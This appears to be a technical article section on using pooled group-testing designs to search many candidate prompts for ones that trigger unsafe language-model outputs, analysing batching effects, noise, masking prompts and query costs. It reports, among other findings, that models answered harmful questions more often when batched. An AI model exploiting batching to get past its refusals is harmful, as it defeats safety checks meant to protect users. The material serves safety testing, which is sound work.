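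The guarantee requires a property called stability, which means that interactions between many tokens quickly become negligible. Formally, if T_r stands for all the effects that involve r deletions at once, its overall size must be at most α(B)/B^r for every positive B, where α(B) does not depend on r. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt with 12 passages on a model with about a billion parameters, and found that the size of T_r fell as r increased over the four values of r they estimated, which is consistent with stability. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that deleting the 12 passages one by one may be faster.

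The bound does not conflict with the earlier minimum of N/c queries, because every evaluation here contains the whole context, so there is no cap. The gradient also provides a separate number for each token, while a judge's verdict provides only one for the whole pool. The method adjusts attention inside the network and calculates gradients, so a tester who can only send prompts and read answers cannot use it. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary query.

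Deleting one item at a time can also miss triggers that testing each item alone would find. Suppose a context contains two triggers, and either is enough to cause an unsafe response. The response stays unsafe when only one is deleted, so neither appears to matter. Deleting a random half of the context is less vulnerable to this problem, because about a quarter of the runs remove both triggers.

### No direct trial on triggering prompts

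No published experiment appears to have pooled candidate prompts and then identified which of them trigger unsafe outputs on their own. Cohen-Wang and colleagues came closest when they detected planted instructions, but they already had the response and only had to trace its source. A tester with 1,000 untested prompts does not know whether any of them triggers an unsafe response.

Some of the laboratory findings carry over to prompts. The antimicrobial trials suggest that when readings are noisy, two appearances can be too few to detect even strong effects. The number of appearances prompts need will depend on how much the judge's scores vary, and it can't be determined from the laboratory figures.

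Known positives are just as useful for prompts. Before a search, a tester can place known triggers among harmless prompts in pools of different sizes and count how often the response stays unsafe. If it stays unsafe in all 30 of 30 pools, the miss rate for triggers of that kind is probably below 10%. The tester should include weak triggers as well as strong ones, because the antimicrobial trials used only strong controls and so did not test weak hits.

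A second model could serve as the counterpart to the second bacterial strain. A tester looking for failures specific to one model could send the same pools to both models and set aside the prompts that cause problems in both. As in the laboratory, this would double the number of tests.

These trials differ from prompt testing in other ways. Smucker and colleagues could keep captopril at the same concentration in every well, but a tester has no comparable way to hold a prompt's influence constant as the pool grows. The prompts in a query also have an order, unlike the compounds in a well. Liang and Zou could train their network to recognise positive groups, but training the target model this way might change the failures the tester wants to find.

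Cohen-Wang and colleagues calculated the exact probability of a fixed response, which doesn't vary from run to run. But a safety tester usually sees one sampled response, and a second response to the same pool may lead to a different verdict. A method that needs 32 runs with exact probabilities could need many more with sampled responses.

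## Does a prompt behave in a pool as it does alone?

A prompt often behaves differently in a pool than it does alone. Before the enzyme screens, Smucker and colleagues checked that captopril worked as well among 30 inert compounds as it did alone. Language models often fail the equivalent check. When Xie and Alanwar moved items from one random batch to another, models changed between 11% and 22% of their verdicts on two tasks, though overall accuracy barely changed.

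### What separability requires

An item's surroundings in a prompt have three parts: its position, the set of other items that share the prompt (its membership), and the order of those other items. Let Y(i, S) be the result for item i in surroundings S. Results are separable if

**Y(i, S) = Y(i, S′)**

for every item and every two surroundings S and S′ that a batch could give it. A tester who wants to find triggers needs a little more than this, because the result in a pool also has to match the result alone. A model could in principle treat an item the same way in every batch of 25 and differently when the item is the only one.

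As noted earlier, the way language models generate text does not guarantee this. Suppose a prompt contains c items, x stands for all their texts together, and the model writes the answers y₁ to y_c in order. The probability of the whole output is

**P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_c | x, y₁, …, y_(c−1))**

Separability would require the factor for item 5 to depend only on item 5 and the shared instructions. But other items can affect a result through their texts and through the model's earlier answers.

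One of Xie and Alanwar's examples is a student's short answer about the range of conditions an organism can tolerate. A four-billion-parameter model graded the answer correct, with a probability of 0.97, when the prompt contained only that answer. In two random batches of 25, the same model graded it only partly correct, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85, and in a third batch it graded it correct. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instructions in the first batch did not change the grade.

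### How many verdicts change

Xie and Alanwar used 2,000 items for each of three tasks. The models rated the harm in social-media comments on a five-level scale, graded short science answers on three levels, and predicted customers' star ratings from the text of their reviews. A cut-off turned each rating into a yes/no decision, such as whether a comment was at least insulting or harassing. The five main models were open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and they always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling at random.

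Each model judged every item alone and in batches of 25, using three independent random divisions of the items. Models also react to changes that shouldn't matter, so the study measured the effects of new item labels, reworded instructions, and small numerical differences in how the hardware runs the calculation. In the table, "trivial change" is whichever of these had the largest effect.

| Task and models | Decisions that differ between two random batches | After a trivial change | Between a batch and the item alone |
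|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and grading, 4–9 billion parameters | 11–22% | 4–8% | 11–20% |
| Harm and grading, 14–32 billion parameters | 6–15% | 2–6% | 6–18% |
| Star ratings, 4–9 billion parameters | 3–4% | 1–2% | 5–6% |

Despite these effects, batching hardly changed AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. For the five main models on the harm and grading tasks, the change was between −0.033 and +0.010. On the harm task, the four larger models had a higher AUROC in batches than alone, although 8% to 15% of their decisions changed from one batch to another.

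Star ratings were the easy task, with an AUROC of 0.96. Models still gave 16% to 21% of the reviews a different rating when the batch changed, but most of these changes were to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the cut-off. Blatantly unsafe or plainly harmless outputs probably behave like the star ratings, and borderline outputs probably behave like the comments and student answers. A model's confidence is only a partial guide to whether its judgement will change. On harm and grading, judgements that a model was sure about when it saw the item alone still changed 6% to 21% of the time.

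In these experiments, the models rated existing texts rather than answering them as prompts, so the percentages apply most directly to a judge that reads several stored outputs at once. A similar effect may occur when a target model answers several candidates in one query, but these percentages don't estimate its size.

### Order, position and membership

Xie and Alanwar changed each part of an item's surroundings separately to find out which mattered. For example, they reordered a batch without changing its members, and gave an item new neighbours without moving it. Subtracting one result from another then gives each part's contribution. For one model on the harm task, a completely new batch changed 14.9% of decisions and reordering the same 25 comments changed 12.8%, so membership accounts for the remaining 2.1 points.

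Across the five models, the order of the other items accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation in an item's underlying score between batches, and the item's own position accounted for 9% to 32%. Membership, meaning which other items were in the batch, accounted for 11% to 22% in a follow-up experiment that measured it more precisely. The remainder came from combinations of position and membership.

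The design matrix in pooled testing records which prompts are in each pool but not their order, so two pools with identical rows can give different outcomes if their prompts are ordered differently. A tester can at least shuffle the order separately for each pool, so that no prompt always follows the same neighbour or always comes last.

Which prompts share a pool may matter more when pools are not random. In a separate test on two collections of Chinese comments, a closed model judged 16 comments at a time. Grouping the comments by topic instead of in file order changed 6.7% of its decisions in one collection and 8.7% in the other. Candidate prompts that a program generated from a few templates could easily end up grouped by topic too.

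Both the earlier verdicts and the other texts in a batch influence a model's verdict. Xie and Alanwar stopped the models just before a verdict and replaced part of what came before it. Swapping in the earlier verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and swapping in that batch's texts changed 9% to 26%. The influence of earlier verdicts also helps explain why the first position is the most stable, since the model writes the first verdict before any others exist. When the other items changed places, 4% of decisions changed for items in first position, compared with 10% to 12% in the later positions tested.

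### What repetition cannot repair

The designs in earlier sections deal with noise by putting each candidate in several pools. That works if the errors average out around the result the tester is trying to measure, but here they only partly do.

One way to average is to have the model judge the same batch in several orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar found that 60% to 69% of the disagreements between batches remained with five orders, and 52% to 60% remained with nine, which takes nine times as many runs as a single order. Reordering cannot remove the effect of which other items are in the batch, and a majority vote also discards how close each verdict was to the cut-off.

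Using new batches each time also varies the membership. But the majority vote then reflects the model's usual verdict on the item in a batch, which can differ from its verdict on the item alone. Suppose a model flags an item in 70% of random batches but does not flag it alone. If the tester wants the verdict on the item alone, a single batch is wrong 70% of the time, and the majority of 15 batches is wrong 95% of the time.

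Such items were common. On average over the five models and the two harder tasks, the verdict from one batch disagreed with the single-item verdict on 16.0% of items. Taking the majority verdict of 15 batches reduced this by about a fifth, to 12.6%.

Some of the remaining disagreement is a general shift in strictness. One model flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them alone and 31% in batches, so at least a third of the comments it flagged alone were not flagged in batches. Such a shift can be corrected by moving the cut-off until the model flags as many items in batches as it does alone. This correction reduced the average disagreement after 15 batches only from 12.6% to 10.4%, so most of the disagreement is specific to individual items.

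On items where the single-item verdict differed from the majority of 15 batches, the majority agreed with the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. For someone who only wants good labels, that is a reason not to treat the single-item verdict as the truth. In a search for triggers, though, the result of testing a prompt alone is the standard by definition.

### Why small shifts in score change many decisions

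Suppose each item has an underlying score, the model flags it when the score passes a cut-off, and the batch shifts the score up or down a little. The decisions that change are mostly for items whose scores were within one shift of the cut-off. Doubling the typical shift about doubles the number of items that close, so the share of decisions that change grows in proportion to the size of the shift. The variance the batch adds grows with the square of that size, so the share grows with the square root of the added variance.

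Xie and Alanwar calculated how often decisions differ between two batches when scores are normally distributed and the cut-off is in the middle. If the batch contributes 1% of the variance in scores, 4.5% of decisions differ. At 10% of the variance, 14.4% differ. AUROC falls much less, because its loss is proportional to the variance itself and shifts in scores in opposite directions partly cancel.

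Their formula also covers cut-offs far from the middle, which are the ones that matter when unsafe outputs are rare. The table applies it to a judge that flags half of all items and to one that flags 0.5%, as in the running example. Each entry is the share of flagged items that would lose their flag in a different batch.

| Share of score variance due to the batch | Judge flags half of the items | Judge flags 0.5% of the items |
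|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 16% |
| 5% | 10% | 36% |
| 10% | 14% | 49% |

In the bottom right cell, about half of the flags disappear and a similar number of new ones appear elsewhere. An accuracy check would barely detect this, because only about 0.5% of all decisions change. The measured share of variance was 6% to 24% on harm and grading and below 1% on star ratings.

The calculation assumes that flagged items are the upper tail of one bell curve, with many others just below the cut-off. If triggers produce outputs far worse than everything else, they form a separate group and far fewer flags would disappear. A tester can find out which case applies by having the judge score a few hundred single outputs and counting how many fall near the cut-off.

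### Evidence that batching is safe on average

Most studies of batching have measured accuracy, and many of their results are reassuring. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies label 3,962 tweets that human experts had already coded. The models received the tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000 and answered four questions about them, such as whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation. For six of the eight models, accuracy in batches of 100 was within two percentage points of accuracy on single tweets. Combining batches of 25 or more with asking several questions at once cut the cost by over 80%.

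The other two models, both small reasoning models from OpenAI, lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. The smaller one, GPT-5-nano, was already getting worse with batches of five. It also sometimes refused to label a large batch until the researchers added an instruction to comply.

Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, found a lower limit on how large a batch can get before accuracy falls. They studied routing, which means choosing the cheapest adequate model for each query, and tested three models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on batches of up to 64. Accuracy stayed nearly level up to about 16 items when the models sorted news stories by topic, and up to about 8 when they solved mathematical word problems. Beyond those sizes it fell sharply, most of all for the smallest model. Some of the largest batches produced repetitive or malformed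 text.

These results and those of Xie and Alanwar can all be true, because two sets of decisions can be equally accurate without being the same decisions. For yes/no labels, let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates in two conditions, and let e₁₂ be the share of items that are wrong in both. The share of labels that differ is

**e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂**

Suppose a judge gets 25% of items wrong when they are presented alone, 25% wrong when they are presented in batches, and 18% wrong in both conditions. Its accuracy is 75% in each condition, but 14% of its decisions differ between the two. If the errors fell on entirely different items, half of its decisions would differ, with the same accuracy.

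Pipal and colleagues ran each condition once, with the tweets in one fixed order, and compared accuracy. Their results therefore don't show how many labels changed between batch sizes. They published the models' raw outputs, so other researchers could count those changes.

The measure that matters depends on the purpose. A social scientist who wants to know what share of tweets oppose a policy can tolerate errors on individual tweets if they roughly cancel out in the total. The same is true of a safety tester who wants only a failure rate. But for a tester who wants a list of triggers, each error is a missed trigger or a false alarm.

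The same difference appears in how Xu, Zhao and Xie predict the effect of a batch. They multiply a model's estimated success on a query sent alone by a factor that depends only on the model and the batch size. This works well for dividing a budget among thousands of queries, but it cannot predict which queries will get a different result in a batch, which anyone searching for triggers needs to know.

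### What cap the evidence suggests

The studies support different caps for different tasks. When a capable model only has to give short labels, batches of 25 to 100 preserve average accuracy. A cap of about eight is safer for tasks in which the model has to work something out and write it down, which is closer to what a target model does with candidate prompts.

Under any cap above one, a prompt may behave differently in a pool than it does alone. Xie and Alanwar found that with five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from the single-item verdict, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items. The smaller batch removed only a modest part of the disagreement, so a tester gains little by choosing very small pools just to reduce it.

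A model may handle pooled prompts differently even when its accuracy holds. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, questions from 13 benchmarks, one at a time or in batches of up to 15. With batching, average accuracy rose slightly, from 75.0% to 78.2%, but the models wrote 76% less reasoning per question, about 710 tokens instead of 2,950, and their final answers were shorter on every task.

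Part of the gain in accuracy came from questions that a model, when given them one at a time, reasoned about for so long that it never answered. On a benchmark, shorter reasoning that reaches the same answer only saves computation, but in a safety test it could raise or lower the number of answers judged unsafe. If a model tends to notice a problem late in its reasoning, a pool might make unsafe answers more common. If an unsafe answer is harmful mainly because it is long and detailed, a pool might shorten it enough that the judge passes it. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

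### When the pool measures a different property

Batching can change refusals far more than it changes ratings. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that six models almost always refused harmful questions that came alone but answered more than half of them when they came in a batch.

A pooled test can therefore measure a different property from the one the tester is looking for. If far more prompts trigger unsafe outputs in a pool than alone, pooling stops being useful.

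Suppose that 5 of 1,000 candidates are triggers but 600 draw unsafe answers in pools of eight. If the judge gives one verdict per pool, nearly every pool is positive, and Dorfman's scheme takes about 1,124 queries, more than testing every candidate alone. If the judge instead gives a separate verdict on each numbered answer, the tester needs 125 pooled queries and 600 retests, or 725 in total, to find the five triggers. With pools of eight and one verdict per pool, Dorfman's scheme loses its advantage over individual testing once about 23% of candidates look unsafe in a pool. Above 38.2%, the ceiling given earlier, no adaptive scheme with yes/no outcomes can beat individual testing.

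A small trial can reveal this problem before a full search. The tester takes prompts that have already given safe outputs when tested alone, puts them into pools of the intended size, and counts how many pools give an unsafe output. Each pool of eight takes one query, plus eight retests if it is positive. If half of these trigger-free pools are positive, screening 1,000 candidates takes at least 625 queries instead of 164. If seven in eight are positive, pooling saves no queries.

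Retests correct these false alarms but cannot find a trigger that produces a safe output when pooled. The next section covers this harder problem.

### When behaviour in company is what matters

Sometimes a model's behavior on the whole pool is what matters. A company that moderates comments 25 at a time needs to know how its model judges them in batches of 25. The same applies to an assistant that answers from ten retrieved documents at once, since nobody will use it with only one. In these cases, a failure in the pool counts regardless of how the model handles each item alone.

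The definition of a trigger then has to change. A natural replacement is to count an item as a trigger if it leads to an unsafe output in more than a set share of realistic pools. The pools should match real use in size, mixture of items and order. The tester must also drop the second stage of Dorfman's scheme, or replace it with retests in new pools, because testing each member of a positive pool alone would clear the items that lead to unsafe outputs only when pooled with others.

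Some applications group items so that they influence each other. *SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to predict how a person would answer survey questions. It puts related questions in the same prompt, with the easier ones first, so that the model can use its earlier predictions for the harder ones. This generally gave more accurate predictions than asking one question per prompt. A tester looking for individual triggers would instead want unrelated candidates in a random order.

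### Masks that keep items apart

A tester who controls the software that runs the model can enforce separability directly. Language models combine information from different parts of a text through a step called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. A mask sets chosen weights to zero. Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, use one to answer many questions about the same document in a single prompt:

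1. The prompt contains the shared instructions and document, followed by all the questions.
2. Each question receives position numbers as if it came directly after the document, so its place in the list makes no difference.
3. The mask lets each token use only the shared text and the earlier tokens of its own question and answer. For every other token, it adds minus infinity to the attention score. The weight is proportional to e raised to that score, so it becomes exactly zero.
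4. Each pass through the network produces the next token of every answer at the same time.

Each answer then comes from the same calculation as if its question were alone. In tests with six models and four collections of questions, between 91.3% and 100% of the answers exactly matched those generated separately, and only one combination of model and collection was below 95%. Rounding caused the mismatches. The answers were very short, averaging at most about six tokens. In a long answer, a rounding difference has more chances to change a word, and everything after that word may differ.

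The mask has to cover the answers as well as the questions. Xie and Alanwar point out that several earlier methods kept the items apart but let the text generated afterwards draw on all of them. In those methods, the items can still influence one another's results.

Isolation can also save time. On questions about short passages, Glavas and colleagues answered four to seven times as many questions per second this way as with standard processing. But the gain comes mostly from processing a shared passage once for many questions. Candidate prompts usually share only brief instructions and may call for long answers, and Glavas and colleagues suggest standard processing for that combination. A safety tester who isolated prompts this way would probably save little time.

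To use the mask, the tester also has to run the model with modified software, which rules out models available only through a company's ordinary interface. The mask does not work with FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for calculating attention, although a more flexible alternative supports it. Glavas and colleagues have not yet built the method into the systems that companies use to serve models at scale.

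If the mask works perfectly, the tester in effect runs 1,000 single tests in 125 calls. The pool design then no longer matters, but the judge must still assess 1,000 answers. A tester without access to the model's software can be sure of the same independence only by sending one prompt per query, perhaps with the shared instructions cached to reduce the cost.

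## Can triggers still be identified when outcomes are random or prompts mask one another?

When outcomes are random, a pooled search takes more queries, but it still saves most of the queries it otherwise would. But if a trigger is weaker in a pool or another prompt masks it, the search may need as many extra queries as testing every candidate alone, and sometimes no number of queries will find the trigger.

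### Triggers that fire only some of the time

Language models usually sample their outputs, so the same prompt can draw a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. Say that a trigger fires when it draws an unsafe output, and let q be the chance that it fires in one query on its own. Suppose for now that it fires equally often in a pool, independently each time. It stays silent through a appearances with probability (1 − q)^a, so the chance that it fires at least once is

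**1 − (1 − q)^a**

With q = 0.3 and four appearances, this is 0.76, so the tester misses about one trigger in four.

Testing each candidate four times on its own also catches 76% of such triggers, but it takes 4,000 queries, compared with 500 in pools of eight. To miss no more than 5%, the tester needs nine readings per candidate with either method, which means 9,000 single queries or 1,125 pooled ones.

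Confirming the suspects uses up some of this eightfold saving. When each prompt appears in nine pools, five triggers make about 14 pools positive, and those pools also contain about 95 safe prompts. Because outputs are random, one safe answer doesn't clear a prompt, so each of the 95 also needs nine single queries. The total is about 2,000 queries, and the two stages together miss about 8% of the triggers. Dorfman's original scheme, which tests each prompt in one pool and retests it once, would find only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3).

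The tester also has to interpret the outcomes differently. COMP clears a candidate after a single negative pool, so it flags a trigger only if the trigger fires every time. The chance of that is q^a, which is below 1% here and falls further with more appearances. Aldridge and colleagues describe a noisy version of COMP that flags a candidate when a large enough share of its pools are positive. With three appearances per candidate, which take 375 queries at a cap of eight, the tester can choose among three rules. The last column assumes that triggers always fire, so its values are upper limits.

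| Flag a candidate if | Triggers caught, q = 0.9 | Triggers caught, q = 0.3 | False suspects on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three pools are positive | 73% | 3% | 0.02 |
| at least two are positive | 97% | 22% | 3 |
| at least one is positive | 99.9% | 66% | 100 |

Belief propagation gets more from the same evidence by repeatedly updating each candidate's probability of being a trigger, using the outcomes of its pools and the current probabilities of the other members. Suppose each candidate appears in four pools and q is 0.3. If nothing else distinguishes the eight members of a positive pool, each has a one in eight chance of being the trigger. If one of them is also in a second positive pool, its probability rises to about 85%. Aldridge and colleagues report that the method works very well in experiments, but nobody has proved a guarantee of its performance.

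### What errors cost in theory

Mathematicians have studied several kinds of error in pooled testing, and most have a plausible counterpart in prompt testing. The error models come from the survey by Aldridge and colleagues, but their causes in prompt testing are inferences.

| Model | What goes wrong | Possible cause with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | Any outcome flips with probability ρ | The judge makes mistakes |
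| Addition noise | A pool without triggers is positive with probability φ | Safe prompts draw unsafe answers in a batch |
| Dilution noise | Each trigger in the pool fails to fire with probability ϑ | The model samples its output |
| Z channel | A pool with triggers is negative with probability ϑ, however many it holds | The judge overlooks an unsafe passage |
| Erasure | The test gives no usable outcome with probability ξ | The output is malformed |

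Dilution noise describes the randomness in the previous section, with ϑ = 1 − q. Despite its name, it does not depend on pool size.

Under symmetric noise, one outcome carries at most 1 − h(ρ) bits of information, where h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). The counting bound therefore becomes

**T ≥ log₂ C(N, K) / (1 − h(ρ))**

for a tester who accepts only a very small risk of error. Fixed designs can get close to this bound when N is large and triggers are rare enough, but only if pools can be as large as the tester likes. A capped pool is almost always negative, so it carries much less information. These are the resulting minimums for the running example:

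| Outcomes that flip | No cap | Cap of eight, fixed pools |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43 | 179 |
| 1% | 47 | 215 |
| 11% | 86 | about 500 |

An error rate of 11% doubles the minimum number of tests when pool size is uncapped and nearly triples it when pool size is capped. Of 125 pools of eight prompts, at least 120 contain no trigger, and at that error rate about 13 of those test positive by mistake. These false positives outnumber the real ones by about three to one.

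For a fixed number of triggers, Aldridge and colleagues give bounds on the number of queries that grow as K log N/(1 − φ) under addition noise (false alarms) and K log N/(1 − ϑ)² under dilution noise (triggers that fail to fire). At the same noise rate, false alarms therefore require fewer extra queries. Erasures are the easiest to handle because the tester can see which queries failed and repeat them. If a tenth of the queries fail at random, repeating them adds about 11% to the total.

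Accepting a few mistakes in the final list saves little testing. If the tester accepts missing a tenth of the triggers, the minimum number of tests for fixed pools falls by only about a tenth, which is what they would save by leaving a tenth of the candidates untested.

When outcomes are counts, a tester can also train a program to allow for errors. Grampurohit and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated searches among 100 items, about six of them positive, with some counts off by one. It did about as well as an established algorithm that was given the exact number of positives. A tester could build measured error rates into the simulated data. The pools in the study held about half of the items, though, so the result doesn't carry over to a cap of eight.

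### Triggers that weaken in a pool

Now suppose that a trigger fires with probability q alone but only q′ in a pool. To keep the chance of a miss below m, the tester needs ln m / ln(1 − q) single queries per candidate, or ln m / ln(1 − q′) appearances in pools. Each appearance costs 1/c of a query. Dividing the first cost by the second gives the factor by which pooling reduces the number of queries:

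**c × ln(1 − q′) / ln(1 − q)**

The permitted miss rate cancels out. For a cap of eight and q = 0.3, the factor falls quickly as the trigger weakens. The query counts are for 1,000 candidates and a first-stage miss rate of at most 5%.

| Chance of firing in a pool (q′) | Saving factor | Appearances | Pooled queries | With retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8 | 9 | 1,125 | about 2,000 |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 14 | 1,750 | about 2,650 |
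| 0.10 | 2.4 | 29 | 3,625 | about 4,500 |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 59 | 7,375 | about 8,300 |

Single testing takes 9,000 queries, so pooling saves almost nothing at q′ = 0.05. When q′ is below about 0.044, pooling takes more queries than single testing, even before any retests.

When triggers always fire if tested alone, pooling has less room for repeated tests, because individual testing needs only one query per candidate. With pools capped at eight candidates, pooling saves queries only if each candidate appears in at most seven pools. Seven appearances catch 95% of these triggers only if they fire in at least 35% of their pools.

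Whether a smaller pool helps depends on how fast the trigger's effect fades as the pool grows. The trigger's strength in pools of size c can be measured by s(c) = −ln(1 − q′), and the saving factor is c × s(c)/s(1). If strength falls in proportion to 1/c, the factor is 1 at every pool size and pooling saves nothing. If it falls as 1/√c, the factor is √c, or about 2.8 for pools of eight, so larger pools are still better.

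A trigger's signal may also drop sharply once pools exceed a certain size. Aldridge and colleagues describe a model in which a pool is sure to test positive only if triggers make up at least a set share of it, and sure to test negative if their share is low enough. If both limits are close to one fifth, a lone trigger is always detected in a pool of five and never in a pool of eight. Testing each prompt in more pools of eight would then not help find it, while a cap of five would make the search work again, with a minimum of 200 queries instead of 125.

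### Prompts that silence a whole pool

An openly harmful prompt may make the model refuse everything in the query, including a trigger that the model would have answered if it were sent alone. Such a prompt is called a masking prompt. The model also refuses a masking prompt sent alone, so the prompt counts as safe.

Group testing has a theory for this, which began with substances that block a reaction in blood tests and drug screens. Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors*, use the standard rule: a pool is positive if and only if it holds at least one trigger and no inhibitor, which here means no masking prompt. Consider four pools of five candidates, where R is a masking prompt:

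| | A | B | C | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If exactly one of the other prompts is a trigger, the outcomes are as follows.

| Trigger | Outcomes if R did not mask | Outcomes with masking |
|---|---|---|
| none | no, no, no, no | no, no, no, no |
| A | yes, yes, no, no | no, yes, no, no |
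| B | yes, no, yes, no | no, no, no, no |
| C | no, yes, no, yes | no, yes, no, yes |
| D | no, no, yes, yes | no, no, no, yes |

R hides B because it is in both of B's pools, so repeating those pools will never reveal B. A still makes pool 2 positive, but COMP would clear A because pool 1 is negative. COMP would clear every candidate, leaving the positive pool unexplained. Such a contradiction shows that the simple rule has failed.

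*Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) defines an inhibitory (s, i)-design as a set of fixed pools that identifies up to s triggers despite up to i inhibitors, or masking prompts. One way to build such a design is to extend the K + 1 rule for error-free pools. If no two candidates share more than one pool, each masking prompt can hide a trigger in at most one of the trigger's pools. With at most r masking prompts and every candidate in K + r + 1 pools, a trigger therefore has at least K + 1 positive pools, while a safe candidate has at most K. For five triggers and one masking prompt, each candidate must appear seven times, which takes 875 queries at a cap of eight. Two masking prompts raise the total to 1,000 queries, as many as testing every candidate individually.

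With random placement, each prompt can appear in fewer pools if the tester accepts missing some triggers. The table gives the chance that every pool containing a given trigger also contains a masking prompt, when pools are capped at eight prompts.

| Share of masking prompts | One appearance | Three appearances | Six appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.03% | below 0.01% |
| 5% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
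| 10% | 52% | 14% | 2% |
| 20% | 79% | 49% | 24% |
| 50% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The lower rows matter because most candidate prompts in a safety test may be requests that the model refuses. If each refusal spread to its whole pool, pooling would find almost no triggers. But refusals don't always spread. Kim and colleagues found that batching made models answer harmful questions more often. A tester has to measure this effect for each model.

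Masking also limits the useful size of a pool. Ganesan and colleagues show that when masking prompts far outnumber triggers, a pool is most likely to be positive if its size is about the number of candidates divided by the number of masking prompts. With 100 masking prompts among 1,000 candidates, the best size is about ten, so a cap of eight adds almost no queries. But even the best pool is positive less than 2% of the time, and the minimum number of queries for fixed pools rises from 179 to about 320.

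Finding the masking prompts, or inhibitors, is much harder, because they can be detected only when they suppress a trigger, and triggers are rare. In the results of Ganesan and colleagues, the number of tests grows as (r + K) log N if the search only has to find the triggers, but as (r²/K) log N if it must also find inhibitors that far outnumber them. Their decoder labels any item that never appears in a positive pool as an inhibitor, which works poorly under a tight cap. At a cap of eight, a safe candidate would need about 130 appearances to have a 99% chance of being in at least one positive pool, and giving every candidate that many would take more than 16,000 queries.

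A known trigger solves much of this problem. *Sublinear decoding schemes for non-adaptive group testing with inhibitors* (2018) shows how to identify an unknown inhibitor from the outcomes it produces together with a known positive item. A tester can use the same idea by placing a reliable known trigger in every pool, so that a safe outcome means that something has silenced it:

1. Put the known trigger and seven candidates in each pool. This takes 143 queries.
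2. If the outcome is safe, test the seven candidates one at a time.
3. Put the remaining candidates into ordinary pools of eight, without the known trigger, and retest the members of positive pools.

With ten masking prompts, the whole search takes about 365 queries. With 100, about half of the pools in step 1 test safe, and the total rises to about 745.

If the model openly refuses the whole pool, the tester can see the refusal without needing a known trigger. The outcome should count as missing rather than negative. Unlike a random erasure, the refusal will probably recur if the tester repeats the same pool, so the tester has to split the pool or mix its members with others.

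*A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors and its potential* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2018) adds hybrid items, which can act as either positive items or inhibitors. An extreme case would be a prompt that triggers an unsafe output alone but makes the model refuse any larger batch. Every pool of two or more prompts that contains it is negative, so pooling cannot find it, however many pools are tested.

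### Prompts that are unsafe only together

Two prompts can each be safe alone but produce an unsafe output when pooled together. Neither is a trigger as defined here, so in a search for triggers they only cause false alarms, which are removed by retesting each prompt alone. Finding such combinations requires a different kind of group testing.

Threshold tests suit interchangeable prompts, such as fragments that each push the model slightly towards an unsafe answer. For prompts that work only in specific combinations, a better fit is what Bui and colleagues call complex group testing, which comes from molecular biology. In this method, a pool is positive if it contains every member of at least one specified group, such as prompts A and D.

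Software testers use a related tool called a locating array, a table of test settings in which every possible set of faulty combinations, up to a chosen number and size, makes a different set of tests fail. A combination can include the absence of something, so "A present and R absent" describes a trigger that R masks. Testers can therefore treat joint effects and masking as the same problem.

A cap makes any search for combinations very expensive. No outcome can implicate a pair that never shares a pool. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and a pool covers c(c − 1)/2 of them, so covering every pair takes at least

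**N(N − 1) / (c(c − 1))**

queries. For 1,000 candidates and a cap of eight, that is 17,840. Covering all groups of three takes almost three million. Without a cap, a pool of 500 covers about a quarter of all pairs at once.

For the same reason, pairs of prompts that are unsafe only together would cause few false alarms in an ordinary search. A single pass of 125 pools covers only 0.7% of the pairs, so even if 1,000 pairs were unsafe, only about seven would have both prompts in the same pool. The false alarms would add at most about 56 retests.

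When two real triggers share a pool, their effects may reinforce or oppose each other. In the simulation described earlier, Smucker and colleagues found that reinforcing interactions made active compounds harder to find and opposing interactions made them easier to find. Neither changed the false-alarm rate.

The +1 and −1 coding of the design probably explains this. If each compound has a main effect of D and the interaction is half that size, the simulated scores rise by these amounts above a pool that contains neither:

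| Interaction | One active compound | Both |
|---|---|---|
| none | D | 2D |
| reinforcing | 0.5D | 2D |
| opposing | 1.5D | 2D |

Under a tight cap, detection depends almost entirely on the middle column. There is no reason to expect this pattern with prompts. If each trigger alone adds D and a reinforcing pair adds more than 2D, reinforcement should not make either trigger harder to find.

### What the tester can do, and what it costs

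Randomising the membership and order of pools requires no extra queries. It cannot prevent masking, but it makes the same prompt unlikely to mask a trigger in every pool. A small cap on pool size helps, because a trigger that appears in three pools of eight shares them with only 21 of the other 999 candidates. Randomising doesn't help if pooling a trigger with any other prompt weakens it.

Testing each prompt in more pools helps both when triggers fire randomly and when other prompts occasionally mask them. But a fixed design takes fewer queries than testing each prompt alone only if the number of pools per prompt is below the maximum number of prompts per pool, so a smaller cap on pool size leaves less room to correct errors by repetition.

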